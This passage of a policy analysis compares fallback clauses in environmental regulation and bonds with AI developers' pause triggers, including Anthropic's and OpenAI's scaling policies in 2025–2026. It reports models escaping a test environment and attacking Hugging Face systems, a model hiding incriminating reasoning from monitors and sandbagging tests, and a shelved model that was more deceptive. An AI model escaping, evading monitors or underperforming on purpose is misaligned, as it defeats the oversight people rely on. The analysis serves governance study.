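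A supplier that makes an alternative compliance payment has complied, so the French code would class its duty as an alternative obligation. *U.S. State Electricity Resource Standards* (Barbose 2026), a yearly survey from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, therefore counts certificates separately from compliance. Most states have met their recent targets with certificates, though small shortfalls are common. Delaware and Maryland have large shortfalls, which Barbose attributes to payments that are low for their region.

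Suppliers in several mid-Atlantic states buy from a common pool of certificates, so scarce certificates go to the states where missing the target costs more. Certificate prices fell by roughly $10 during 2025 to about $25 at the end of the year, which implies a price of around $35 at the start. Maryland's payment for missing the 2024 target was $27.50 per megawatt-hour for most renewable power. A supplier short of 100,000 certificates would have spent $3.5 million on them at $35 each, or $2.75 million on payments. In a neighboring state with a payment of, say, $45, the same supplier would buy the certificates.

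Maryland's suppliers handed in fewer renewable energy certificates each year, from 16.1 million for 2022 to 7.9 million for 2023 and about 7.0 million for 2024, according to the Maryland Public Service Commission's *Renewable Energy Portfolio Standard* (2025). The 2024 requirement was 36.2 percent of 55.2 million megawatt-hours, or about 20 million certificates, so suppliers covered only about a third of it with renewable power. (These estimates are rough because some small utilities have a lower requirement.) Payments for 2024 were by far the largest in the program's history because, according to the commission, paying cost less than buying certificates in many cases.

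New England has the same kind of fallback with the opposite result. Barbose reports certificate prices near $40, just below the payment in the region's larger states, so suppliers there generally save money by buying certificates. The payment acts as a price cap, and a difference of a few dollars determines whether suppliers rarely pay it or usually comply by paying it.

Maryland's schedule makes the problem likely to continue, because the fallback payments fall as the required share of renewable power rises. The required share goes from 36.2 percent in 2024 to 52.5 percent in 2030. Over the same years, the general payment drops from $27.50 to $22.35, and the payment for a shortfall in solar power drops from $60 to $22.50.

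Suppliers may not bear the cost themselves. Maryland's law, as FindLaw publishes it, lets a supplier recover the payment from its customers when paying is the cheapest option for those customers. This protects households from needlessly high bills, but it also leaves the supplier with little of its own money at stake.

A payment could still serve the original purpose if the state spent it on renewable power. Maryland puts the money in a fund that is supposed to support new renewable projects, especially in poorer communities. But the Maryland General Assembly's *Analysis of the FY 2027 Maryland Executive Budget* (2026) records that the state used $200 million of it for credits on household electricity bills in fiscal 2026, and the fiscal 2027 budget allows another $100 million if the legislature agrees. Customers pay the fee through their electricity bills, so the credits return some of their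 money instead of funding new renewable projects.

A shortfall doesn't always mean that a supplier chose to pay. Berkeley Lab's *State Electricity Resource Standards* (2025) found that 9 of 16 states had met their latest targets for solar or small local generation. Among the others, Arizona had more than enough solar panels, but many did not count under its rules, and a utility in New Mexico kept receiving waivers. The survey also attributed Maryland's and Delaware's shortfalls partly to new demand from Virginia, so the low payment was probably not the only cause.

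### Fines for engines and cars

Congress created nonconformance penalties in 1977 so that a strict new standard would not drive heavy-duty engine manufacturers with lagging technology out of business. A manufacturer pays a penalty for each engine that misses the standard, and the penalty rises over time. EPA must set it high enough to remove any competitive advantage over manufacturers that comply.

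Navistar, an American truck maker, needed this help in 2012. EPA had announced in 2001 that engines would have to meet a much lower limit on nitrogen oxides by 2010. Navistar's main rivals installed equipment that treats the exhaust with a urea solution. Navistar chose a different technology, which did not reach the limit, and covered the gap with credits from cleaner engines it had sold earlier. When the credits began to run out, EPA issued an emergency rule in January 2012 without first asking for public comment. The rule let manufacturers pay up to $1,919 per engine.

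Navistar's rivals sued, and in *Mack Trucks v. EPA* the D.C. Circuit struck down the rule that June. EPA had issued it without proper notice, and the only emergency was Navistar's financial trouble. EPA then went through the full procedure and set a maximum penalty of $3,775, but the court struck down that rule too in 2013 because EPA had not given proper notice of a change. By then Navistar had decided to adopt the same technology as its rivals.

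The judges ruled on procedure, so the case does not show that the penalty was too low. It does show that when a regulator adds a fallback late, companies that paid to comply on time may object. Mack and the others had spent money to meet the standard, and a cheap alternative for Navistar would have put them at a disadvantage, so they had a reason to challenge it and the lawyers to do so.

Fuel-economy fines lasted much longer. From the late 1990s until the late 2010s, a car maker whose fleet missed the federal standard owed $5.50 per car for each tenth of a mile per gallon it fell short. A shortfall of three miles per gallon cost $165 a car. That is a small part of the price of a luxury sedan, and several European makers paid the fines year after year.

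American makers treated the same fine differently. In a 2013 study of the standards, the economist Mark Jacobsen divided the industry into European firms that paid the fine, Asian firms that comfortably exceeded the standard, and Detroit firms that stayed close to it. Detroit's managers seem to have regarded missing the standard as breaking the law, which might bring lawsuits and bad publicity. In Cooter's terms, they treated the fine as a sanction, while the European firms treated it as a price. The difference did not last. Fiat Chrysler, now part of Stellantis, began paying large fines for cars from the 2016 model year, and General Motors paid about $128 million for 2016 and 2017.

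The government had raised the rate to $17 per tenth by the 2024 model year, so the same three-mile miss would have cost $510 a car. In July 2025 Congress cut the rate to zero. The change also covered earlier model years if the government had not yet told makers what they owed, and regulators said they would seek no fines for model years 2022 onward. The law still requires makers to meet the standards, but a company that cares only about consequences now has no reason to obey it. Makers that had beaten the standard lost most of the market for their surplus credits.

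### Replacing a wetland

The United States has a national goal of no net loss of wetlands, and anyone who wants to fill one to build on it usually needs a permit from the Army Corps of Engineers. Under a 1990 agreement between the Army and EPA, the applicant must first avoid the damage where practicable, then minimize what remains, and only then compensate by restoring or creating wetlands elsewhere.

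The National Research Council's *Compensating for Wetland Losses Under the Clean Water Act* (2001) reports that between 1993 and 2000 the Corps allowed developers to fill about 24,000 acres and required about 42,000 acres in compensation. The council still concluded that the program was not meeting the goal of no net loss of wetland functions, such as storing floodwater and sheltering wildlife. Some developers had never built the promised wetlands, others had built poor ones, and the records were too incomplete to show how many. The council also warned that nobody could reliably recreate certain types, such as bogs and fens, and strongly recommended avoiding damage to them.

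Later research supports the warning. David Moreno-Mateos and colleagues (2012) compared 621 restored or created wetlands around the world with natural ones. Even a century after restoration, the restored sites had on average about a quarter less plant and animal life and stored less carbon in their soils. Recovery varied widely, and large wetlands in warm climates recovered faster than small ones in cold climates.

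The location of replacement wetlands also matters. Daniel Aronoff and Will Rafey studied Florida, where developers buy credits from companies that restore wetlands in bulk. They estimate that this trade produced $2.2 billion in private gains between 1995 and 2018 compared with preserving the original wetlands, but it also moved wetlands away from places where they had protected people from floods. A tax that varied with local flood risk would have prevented $1.3 billion of damage and kept more than two-thirds of the gains. This kind of fallback can therefore be worthwhile, but only if developers pay for the difference between what they destroy and what they provide.

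Compensation can also weaken the duty that comes before it. Shari Clare and colleagues (2011) found that officials and developers often skip avoidance and go straight to negotiating compensation. One reason is that counting acres of new wetland is much easier than proving that a shopping center could have gone somewhere else. The federal rules of 2008 improved compensation by favoring wetland banks, in which a company begins restoring wetlands before developers buy credits. Banks reduce the risk that the replacement never appears, but they probably also make compensation more convenient, which doesn't encourage avoidance.

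### Bonds with a penalty rate

A sustainability-linked bond is a loan from investors with an interest rate that rises, usually by 0.25 percentage points, if the borrower misses a stated target, such as a cut in emissions. The borrower chooses the target and can spend the money on anything.

Suppose a company issues an eight-year, €500 million bond and checks whether it has met its target at the end of year six. If it misses, it pays an extra €1.25 million in each of the last two years, or €2.5 million in all. The same miss would cost €7.5 million if the check came at the end of year two. If the terms allow early repayment, the company could repay the bond at the end of year six and avoid the extra interest, although it might owe a fee. In a 2022 World Bank paper, Imtiaz Ul Haq and Djeneba Doumbia describe late target dates and early repayment as structural loopholes.

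The borrower may save money overall even if it pays the penalty. Julian Kölbel and Adrien-Paul Lambillon (2022) compared these bonds with ordinary bonds from the same companies and found that, on average, investors accepted a lower interest rate on the linked bonds. For many borrowers, the saving was larger than the maximum penalty. If the company above saved just 0.1 percentage points for eight years, it would save €4 million and risk a €2.5 million penalty. The study covered the market's early years, when such bonds were fashionable, so the discount may since have shrunk.

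The Italian power company Enel sold the first bond of this type in 2019 and later missed a target on many of its other such bonds. It had promised to limit its power plants' emissions to 148 grams of carbon dioxide equivalent per kilowatt-hour by 2023, but they reached 160. Enel blamed the energy crisis that followed Russia's invasion of Ukraine, when Italy burned more coal to save gas, but the interest rates still went up. An extra 0.25 percentage points on the roughly €10 billion of affected bonds comes to €25 million a year, compared with Enel's ordinary profit of about €6.5 billion for 2023.

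Under the bond terms, one number published by Enel triggered the payment, so nobody had to sue the company or prove that it was at fault. However, the payment was too small to have changed how Enel ran its plants in an energy crisis, and the money went to bondholders rather than to cutting emissions.

### Which fallbacks did some good

The table sorts these fallbacks by four features. A fallback is additional if it reduces the harm in a way that would not have happened otherwise.

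| Fallback | Automatic? | Additional? | Costly? | Can anyone undo the harm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean-air contingency measures | Yes, once EPA announces the failure | Yes, since the court rulings | Depends on what the state offers | Not for people who breathed the air |
| Renewable-energy payments | Yes, every year | Only if the state spends the money on new supply | Less than the duty in Maryland, slightly more in New England | Partly, by building more later |
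| Engine penalties | No, EPA must first offer them for a standard | No | Meant to match the cost of complying | No |
| Fuel-economy fines | Mostly, until 2025 | No | Low for luxury makers, and now zero | No |
| Wetland compensation | No, officials set it in each permit | Yes, if the new wetland works | Often less than building elsewhere | Sometimes, over decades |
| Linked bonds | Yes | No | Very little | No |

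Making a fallback automatic did not make it effective. Enel's penalty was the most automatic of these fallbacks and probably one of the weakest. It prevented disputes over whether Enel had to pay, but that helps only if the payment is large enough to matter or funds something that reduces the harm. The clean-air measures take much longer to start, but once they do, fewer cars are exempt from smog checks and fewer people burn wood on high-pollution days.

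Whether a fallback costs more than the original duty depends on what the duty costs at the time. Maryland's legislators fixed a schedule of fallback payments years ahead, and the price of certificates later rose above it. Tying the fallback to the cost of the duty, as EPA tries to do with its engine penalties, avoids this problem but requires an accurate estimate of that cost.

A payment made afterwards, however large, is a poor substitute for preventing harm that nobody can undo, such as the destruction of a bog or the theft of a model's weights.

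## What happened when developers reached their own triggers?

Anthropic reached one of its triggers in May 2025, when it could no longer show that a new model was below its weapons threshold. Its safeguards were ready, so it did not have to stop anything, but nine months later it dropped the promise that would have required it to pause if they had not been ready. OpenAI faced a more serious trigger in August 2026, when it could not rule out that a forthcoming model, Astra, had Critical cyber capability. It stopped some training, though its written halt rule was not the main reason.

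### Anthropic, March to May 2025

Anthropic edited its policy twice that spring. The March edit, about two months before the company released its first ASL-3 model, dropped the promise to define the ASL-4 tests first. Anthropic's reasons were plausible, but the edit also meant that unfinished tests could no longer delay that model.

The other edit took effect on 14 May and removed the requirement that the ASL-3 Security Standard stop theft by sophisticated insiders. Eight days later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards activated. It is hard to see why Anthropic needed the narrower standard that week if it could already meet the wider one. A more charitable explanation is that people are most likely to notice a standard is badly drafted when they first check their work against it. The published text is consistent with both explanations, so outsiders can't use it to tell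 which is right.

Anthropic treated Opus 4 as if it were above the weapons threshold. It had not established that the model was, but the policy required this treatment in cases of doubt. To meet the Deployment Standard, Anthropic had built classifiers, separate programs that check users' requests and the model's answers and block dangerous material. It also published a report on the safeguards. Anthropic judged that it met both standards at launch, so it did not have to take interim measures, withdraw the model, delete any weights or pause training.

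The fallback tiers may have mattered even though none took effect, because a company that expects to lose a launch if its safeguards are late has a reason to finish them. Anthropic says that it improved its classifiers to comply with the Deployment Standard, and that making safeguards a launch requirement showed a growing staff how important they were. This account comes from the company that wrote the policy, and nobody can observe what it would have built without one. But Anthropic names a particular safeguard and a particular rule, and its account fits the cost model, since it could meet ASL-3 at what it called "reasonable costs", while a late flagship model would have been expensive. Other companies built similar filters under less detailed policies, so Anthropic would probably have done some of this work anyway.

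ASL-3 was also a much easier test of the policy than ASL-4 would have been, because Anthropic could meet the ASL-3 requirements without outside help.

### The rewrite of February 2026

Earlier versions of Anthropic's safety policy required certain safeguards before the company could train or release a sufficiently dangerous model, which implied that it would stop without them. Version 3.0, published on 24 February 2026, separates the measures Anthropic plans to take whatever its rivals do from a more ambitious set that it recommends to the whole industry, and the announcement does not contain the word "pause".

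Anthropic explained that its triggers were much vaguer than it had expected. Its models passed most of the biology tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results did not show that the risk was high either. The company supported a large laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were ambiguous, and such trials take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they end. Anthropic could deal with the uncertainty internally by adding safeguards as a precaution. But it had also hoped that reaching a threshold would persuade governments and other companies to act, and few of them were persuaded when it could say only that it could not rule out the risk.

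Vague triggers are a good reason to draft better ones, but not enough reason to drop a pause. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy already had a rule for doubtful cases, and the company had followed it with Opus 4.

Anthropic's argument about security is stronger. It cited a report by RAND, an American research organisation, on protecting model weights. RAND's highest standard, SL5, is meant to stop top-priority operations by the world's most capable attackers. The report calls it "currently not possible" and expects that a company would need help from national security agencies to reach it. If Anthropic had tied training to a standard like that, it could not have ended the pause on its own. It had left ASL-4 and ASL-5 largely undefined, so it could have defined them as something it knew it could achieve. It rejected this option because doing so "would undermine the intended spirit" of the policy.

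Anthropic deserves some credit for saying openly that it might be unable to comply, instead of quietly lowering the standard. However, a promise to stop without adequate safeguards matters most when those safeguards can't be achieved. The conditional pause was a compromise with people who doubted that safeguards would arrive in time and would have preferred an immediate stop. Once Anthropic came to share their doubts about the highest levels, it removed the condition that would have triggered a stop.

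Anthropic also blamed politics. It had hoped governments would help with the hardest safeguards once the dangers were clear, but found that they were prioritizing competitiveness and growth. California, New York and the European Union had begun to require developers to publish safety frameworks, which Anthropic counts among the successes of its policy, but none of those rules would have provided the security help that RAND thought necessary.

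Karnofsky, by then an Anthropic employee, defended the rewrite. He argued that a pause by one company may not make the world safer if its rivals carry on. That depends on who the rivals are and how they would respond. He also thought the old policy had given the company an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold.

This second argument is consistent with the cost model, in which a company that decides for itself whether it has reached a trigger stays silent if the fallback is a halt. Employees who interpret borderline results would face the same pressure. One who says that the model may have crossed the threshold could cause the company to shut down its main training run, while work continues if a colleague reads the same result generously.

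Anthropic does not appear to have done this in May 2025, since it declared a trigger reached in a doubtful case. But declaring this was easy because the safeguards were ready. Karnofsky's argument concerns a level where the safeguards are not ready, and Anthropic rewrote its policy before the argument could be tested. The argument also supports a different remedy, which is to keep the commitment to halt and let someone outside the company judge whether the trigger has been reached.

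Critics objected that Anthropic had led them to believe the policy was binding. It did bind Anthropic's staff while it was in force, and in May 2025 they apparently followed it. But Anthropic could always amend the policy, and had done so several times before version 3.0, so a critic who had read the amendment clause knew that the rules might change. Still, correcting a threshold is different from removing the consequence that gives every threshold its force. Someone who took a job at Anthropic, or accepted a weaker law, because the company had said it would stop would have reason to feel misled when it removed that consequence. Anthropic's own description supports these critics. The company says it wanted the policy to make staff treat safeguards as requirements for training and launching models, and a requirement is weak if the company drops it when it expects to fail.

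GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, reached a mixed verdict on the rewrite, which seems about right. Version 3.0 gives outsiders much more information about what Anthropic has and has not done, but a weaker assurance about what it will do next. Anthropic could have published the extra information without dropping the pause, but if Karnofsky is right about incentives, the threat of a halt would have made the reports less candid. The value of the change therefore depends on how candid the new reports are and whether anyone acts on them.

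### What replaced the promise

Anthropic now has to publish a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which sets out its plans for security, alignment (making models behave as intended), safeguards and policy. The goals are "nonbinding but publicly-declared", and Anthropic promises to grade its progress openly. Goals in the first Roadmap included pursuing unconventional research on information security, developing an automated method of attacking Anthropic's systems that would outperform the hundreds of people in its bug bounty programme, and keeping complete central records of its critical development work. AI would search these records for signs of misconduct by people or models.

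Suppose Anthropic aims to finish those records by October but is only halfway done by then. Under the Roadmap, it publishes a poor grade and continues training. The cost model calls this fallback "publish an explanation". It is the cheapest of the three, and a company that cares only about cost would miss any goal that costs a significant amount to meet. Anthropic hopes that public goals will still push it to act, as launch requirements did in 2025. Unlike a missed launch requirement in 2025, however, a bad grade cannot delay a product.

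The other new document is the Risk Report, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months with some redactions. It must explain how a model's capabilities, the ways it could cause harm and the safeguards in place fit together, and assess the overall risk. It must also address any gap between Anthropic's actual safeguards and those it recommends to the industry. Outsiders could not learn about such a gap under version 2.2, because Anthropic reported that it met a standard without saying how far it was from a better one. In some circumstances, outside experts must review the report and publish their assessment. Anthropic's models did not require such a review when version 3.0 came out, though the company had begun trial reviews.

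Anthropic kept the ASL-3 safeguards and says it has continued to improve them, so existing models remained protected after the rewrite. But the rewrite removed the requirement to stop if a model reached the next level of danger.

Anthropic has since amended the new policy several times. By version 3.4, its firm promise to delay applied only when it had a clear lead over its rivals. Such a delay can end because Anthropic has lost its lead, even if the model is no safer than before.

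In August 2026, Anthropic did not follow OpenAI in announcing a pause. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Anthropic said that its guardrails prevented the kind of misaligned behaviour that might require one. The same report describes both companies as slowing some releases, but adds that "neither is stopping". Anthropic may have been right about its guardrails, but its new policy did not require it to prove this before continuing.

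### OpenAI, July to September 2026

OpenAI had not revised its April 2025 framework when Astra arrived, so the placeholder duty to halt development at Critical was still in force.

In July 2026, before OpenAI had announced anything about Astra's abilities, other OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company immediately shut off frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It restored a more restricted form of code execution fairly quickly, then reviewed the remaining work case by case. It also paused reinforcement learning (RL) for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. RL is a stage of training in which a model practises tasks and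 earns rewards for doing them well.

On the night of 6 August, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, and it published this finding the next day. A model reaches Critical if, for instance, it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI introduced stricter security controls, including isolated test environments and better protection for the weights. It paused the work on Astra that did not yet meet these controls and let the rest continue. OpenAI told Axios about the finding first, and *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (Axios, 2026) described the slowdown as required by the framework. A few days later, *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (Axios, 2026) suggested that this might be the first public case of a leading developer slowing a model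 specifically because of its cyber abilities.

By 18 August some of Astra's training and testing met the new controls, but a significant amount of work was still on hold. The company's largest planned RL run was also on hold while it gathered evidence from smaller ones. OpenAI now monitored all RL training and tests that used tools, for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, its best public model at the time. For Astra it monitored every use of tools. The monitoring took about 20 percent as much computing power as the activity being monitored.

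The new monitoring rules contain a small fallback duty that is better drafted than the halt because it sets a deadline and favours stopping when there is doubt. If the system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity if they cannot conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The duty also applies to one activity at a time, so a pause disrupts far less work than a halt to all development, and staff have less reason to explain the alarm away. However, OpenAI wrote the duty as an expectation, and its own employees decide whether an alarm is false.

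OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August. Four days later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that Astra was the first OpenAI model to meet the Critical threshold and that its safeguards were good enough for release. The company released it as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, with tighter limits on who could use its advanced cyber abilities.

OpenAI had some room to argue that Astra was only at the High level, because Irregular, a security company that tested the model separately, saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). But OpenAI's own experts watched Astra break into a well-protected browser and an operating system using flaws it had found itself. OpenAI chose the stricter label. It also published its doubts in August, before the safeguards were ready, although the cost model would have predicted silence. The cost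 model omits some reasons to disclose. After the Hugging Face incident, the chance of exposure was probably high, and another surprise would have badly damaged OpenAI's credibility.

### Why OpenAI paused, and what ended the pause

OpenAI stopped several different things, and the causes were not the same.

| What stopped | Main reason | What ended the stop |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier models in research clusters with code execution or internet tools, July | Hugging Face incident | A check of each piece of work |
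| RL training on models intended for release, two weeks | Hugging Face incident | Stronger isolation and wider monitoring |
| Astra work below the new security bar, from 7 August | Possible Critical capability | Each piece of work met the new controls |
| Largest planned RL run, until 28 August | Both, plus a decision to demand more evidence of alignment | New safety and security requirements in place |
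| Release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | Poor results in alignment tests | OpenAI released a later model in November |

The incident prompted the two-week pause. OpenAI wrote on 1 September that it had paused "after the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident" to harden its training infrastructure. The system card also places the incident and new controls on training before the finding about Astra and further controls. Deepa Seetharaman also reported that the incident led to the pause.

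The framework could not have required that pause. Its halt applies at Critical, and the first model OpenAI placed at that level, Astra, had no part in the incident. The models involved did real damage without having been placed at Critical. A trigger based on capability will miss a model that is below the threshold but behaves unexpectedly badly. Before July, OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on internal deployments and frontier RL runs, which it considered the riskiest work, and had not covered every test that used tools.

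OpenAI's pause of some Astra work comes closer to the written rule, because OpenAI tied the pause to the Critical threshold. But the rule required OpenAI to halt further development, and it halted only the activities that did not meet its new controls.

OpenAI could defend this by saying that Astra had not yet reached Critical on 7 August, since being unable to rule out that a model has reached Critical is different from finding that it has. The framework's section on models that OpenAI forecasts to reach Critical calls for extra safeguards during development and does not itself mention a halt. Alternatively, OpenAI could say that by writing stricter controls it had specified a Critical standard, which ended any halt almost as soon as it began. Its posts of 7 August, 18 August and 1 September neither call the new controls the Critical standard nor cite the duty to halt, so it is unclear which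 defence OpenAI would choose.

Anthropic's version 2.2, with its rule for doubtful cases, would have ruled out the first defence. The difference matters because it affects when the trigger was met. OpenAI announced that Astra had definitely reached Critical only after it had restarted the large run. If that announcement marked the trigger, OpenAI never had to halt anything under its own rule, because the safeguards were already in place. If the 7 August statement was the trigger instead, the Astra work that continued under the new controls was permissible only if those controls met a Critical standard.

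The hold on the largest run looks most like the halt its drafters had in mind. OpenAI stopped a major piece of development, set stricter requirements and resumed once they were in place. Yet it said its approach "builds on and extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework". It had required more evidence that its models behave as intended, a condition the framework did not contain. The best explanation is that the incident started the slowdown, the finding about Astra widened it, and OpenAI's managers decided at their discretion how far it went. The written rule probably helped, since without a Critical threshold OpenAI would have had nothing to announce on 7 August, but the rule did not determine what stopped or for how long.

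OpenAI also decided when to resume. Its Safety Advisory Group recommended the public launch and its leadership approved it, as the framework provides. The company had evidence for the decision. In its tests, Astra refused 91.5 percent of disguised requests for forbidden cyber help, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. In another test, modelled on the Hugging Face incident, researchers gave models very hard tasks and checked whether they attacked the surrounding security systems instead. Sol did so in 56 percent of runs without its usual safeguards, and Astra never did.

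These results are encouraging but should be read with some caution. OpenAI had designed the second test around a failure it already knew about. Six days after the release, it added to the system card that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability in other settings. One of its three main safeguards had also become weaker. OpenAI relies partly on reading a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, and its *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra was less likely than Sol to include incriminating information in that reasoning. Astra could also underperform on tests without being noticed when researchers told it to. A policy that allowed release only if monitoring was at least as good as before would have delayed Astra for longer. The April 2025 text required only that the safeguards as a whole sufficiently reduce the risk.

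### The new framework and the next two models

OpenAI announced on 18 August that it would revise the Preparedness Framework to cover safeguards throughout training as well as at release, and to better reflect what future models could do. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) noted that most of the framework dated from 2023. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, linked the decision to both the breach and Astra.

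The announcement came just after the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team responsible for the framework in July. OpenAI disputed the report and said the team remained, according to an updated version of *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026). The dispute matters because the framework's promises depend on staff who have the time and authority to test models before a launch.

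OpenAI released Astra without waiting for the revision. It assessed the model under the existing framework in September, using safeguards it had worked out over the previous few weeks. This was at least better than suspending the old rules while writing new ones. But OpenAI chose the requirements for a Critical model while it had one waiting for release, a situation companies can avoid by setting their standards in advance.

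At the end of September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier RL run. Ideally this would amount to a safety case, a full argument from evidence that the risk is acceptable, like those in aviation or nuclear power. OpenAI called that standard aspirational and said it was still working on a framework to codify the practice. Under the 2025 text, training continues by default unless a model reaches Critical. If OpenAI adopts the proposed rule, training will continue only after someone has written down why it is safe.

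On the same day, 28 September, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, less than a month after releasing GPT-6 Astra. Saachi Jain, the company's safety chief, said the new model had fallen short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to the tasks it was authorised to do. OpenAI shelved the release because of how the model behaved rather than because of a new capability threshold.

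GPT-6.2 Astra came out in mid-November. At about the same time, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described the company's safeguards from research to public release and acknowledged that stricter requirements were slowing its releases. If GPT-6.2 took the place OpenAI had planned for GPT-6.1, the next flagship was delayed by about a month. That is short in most industries, but OpenAI's rivals were releasing new models every few weeks.

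### What two cases can show

Both companies put real safeguards in place around the time they reached a trigger, and OpenAI accepted delays and an ongoing loss of computing power. This is some evidence that companies won't ignore their own policies whenever following them is inconvenient. It is weaker evidence that fallback clauses work, because Anthropic never had to use one and OpenAI's longest documented stops lasted weeks. Neither company has faced the situation that Anthropic and its critics disagreed about, in which a safeguard is years away and stopping would mean falling far behind.

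Both also revised their rules close to when they would start to bind, but the timing alone does not show bad faith. Companies learn most about a safeguard when they try to build it, so they are also most likely to find mistakes in the policy then. A fairer test is whether the old text would have required a stop that the new text does not. Anthropic's rewrite fails this test by the company's own account, because the company expected that it might be unable to meet the higher requirements alone. The March 2025 edit fails it too, unless the ASL-4 tests were ready. OpenAI's changes in August mostly added conditions for training, and its proposal on safety documentation would add another. The important question is whether the revised framework keeps a duty to halt at Critical or replaces it with a judgment about each model.

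OpenAI's experience also suggests that discretion can be a strength in a policy as well as a weakness. Its managers paused training for an event that no written trigger covered, and shelved a model for failing tests of its behaviour. A company that did only what its framework required might have done neither. But the managers used the same discretion to decide that Astra's partial pause was enough and that the large run could restart, and nobody outside the company could have held them to a different decision.

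These cases are also hard to learn from because a trigger becomes public only when a company declares it. Anthropic declared one when its safeguards were ready, and OpenAI declared one just after an incident that had drawn attention to its testing. If another developer had found a similar result, interpreted it generously and carried on, outsiders would not know about it and could not compare it with these two.

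## Can one developer's pause depend on what its rivals do?

A developer can make its promise to pause depend on what its rivals do in two ways. A release clause lowers its duty when rivals are careless, and a matching clause raises its duty when rivals are more careful. Both clauses require the developer to know what its rivals are doing, which they usually keep secret.

### When a careless rival lowers the duty

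Under its first policy, in 2023, Anthropic could loosen its restrictions substantially in an extreme emergency, but only in consultation with governments. The policy's example was a rogue state scaling AI so recklessly that it would probably cause an imminent global catastrophe, when AI could help with the defence.

In October 2024 Anthropic replaced this with a clause that an ordinary competitor could trigger. If another developer had passed a capability threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, and this posed a serious risk to the world, Anthropic might lower its own safeguards on the grounds that its models would add only a little to the risk. In return it promised to acknowledge the overall danger and to put significant effort into persuading the US government to regulate. This lobbying was the only government involvement the new clause required, whereas the 2023 clause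 brought governments in before Anthropic loosened anything.

OpenAI's 2025 framework has a stricter test. OpenAI may adjust its safeguards if it can "rigorously confirm" that another developer has built or released a model with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards. A rival that is merely close to doing so is not enough. OpenAI must also meet three conditions:

- It judges that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
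- It publicly acknowledges the change.
- It keeps its safeguards more protective than the rival's and shares information to back this up.

The last condition prevents two developers with the same clause from repeatedly undercutting each other. The stricter one can weaken its safeguards towards the laxer one's level, but the laxer one cannot then drop below the stricter one. The least careful developer still determines how far the others can weaken theirs. If a rival's filters stop 60 percent of dangerous requests, OpenAI could let its own fall from 99 percent to 70 percent and still be more protective.

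The condition about overall risk should rule that out, but its wording makes it easy for OpenAI to count only marginal risk, the risk its own model adds. Suppose one poorly safeguarded model creates a 5 percent chance of a catastrophe, and each further one adds half a percentage point. Each later developer can truthfully call its own addition small, but ten of them would double the total risk to 10 percent.

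Under OpenAI's framework, the Safety Advisory Group also considers the "baseline risk from other deployments" when it judges whether safeguards are sufficient, meaning what rivals have already released and how well they protect it. The group could therefore accept weaker safeguards because of a rival's release without treating this as an adjustment, and the three conditions would not apply.

Anthropic's current policy, version 3.4, addresses careless rivals through its Risk Reports. If Anthropic decides to go ahead with a risky model partly because rivals already pose similar risks, it must use the report to compare its safeguards with theirs, explain how much the comparison affected its decision, and describe what it did to encourage regulation. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer can normally approve a report themselves, but if the comparison plays a major role, the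 board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve it. Anthropic has tougher rules than OpenAI on who approves the decision, but it does not have to keep its safeguards stronger than the careless rival's. It promises only to keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3, whatever others do.

### When a careful rival raises the duty

An appendix to the same policy sets out what Anthropic will do in three competitive situations. In two of them it may have to delay, but only if "highly capable" models are involved. Anthropic will consider a model highly capable if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if the pace of AI progress has doubled and automated research is a plausible reason. Doubling is a demanding standard, because if a normal year multiplies the effective scale of training by 9, a year at double pace multiplies it by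 81. In July 2026 Anthropic added that steady progress would not count, even if progress would have slowed without AI's help.

If Anthropic alone has a highly capable model, or is about to have one, it must delay until it can make a strong safety argument or loses its lead. This commitment takes effect when there is "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon have such a model, which would require showing that none exists inside other companies. Rivals' products reveal little about this, because a developer can use a new model internally long before selling it. Accounts of each rival's computing power and reports from evaluators who work inside the rivals would be better evidence.

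In another situation, Anthropic has "strong evidence" that every competitor with a highly capable model, or close to having one, can make a strong argument for its safety. Anthropic must then match or exceed those competitors' overall risk reduction, and delay until it does. To know that it is in this situation, Anthropic would need to see its rivals' safety arguments in enough detail to check them. Companies may be reluctant to share that much detail, since a good description of a safeguard can help people get around it.

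The remaining commitment covers single safeguards and does not depend on highly capable models. Anthropic will make "a significant effort" to match a safeguard adopted by a competitor if it is significantly better than Anthropic's own and Anthropic could match it at similar or lower cost. A published test of a rival's misuse filter that includes the filter's running costs might be enough evidence. This commitment is the easiest to trigger, but Anthropic says it will not necessarily delay anything to meet it.

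The table shows what Anthropic must do once it has a highly capable model.

| Rivals with such a model, or close to one | Their safety arguments | Anthropic's duty to delay |
|---|---|---|
| None | Not relevant | Until it can make a strong safety argument or loses its lead |
| At least one | All strong | Until it matches them |
| At least one | At least one is weak | None |
| Anthropic can't tell | Anthropic can't tell | Whatever it judges best |

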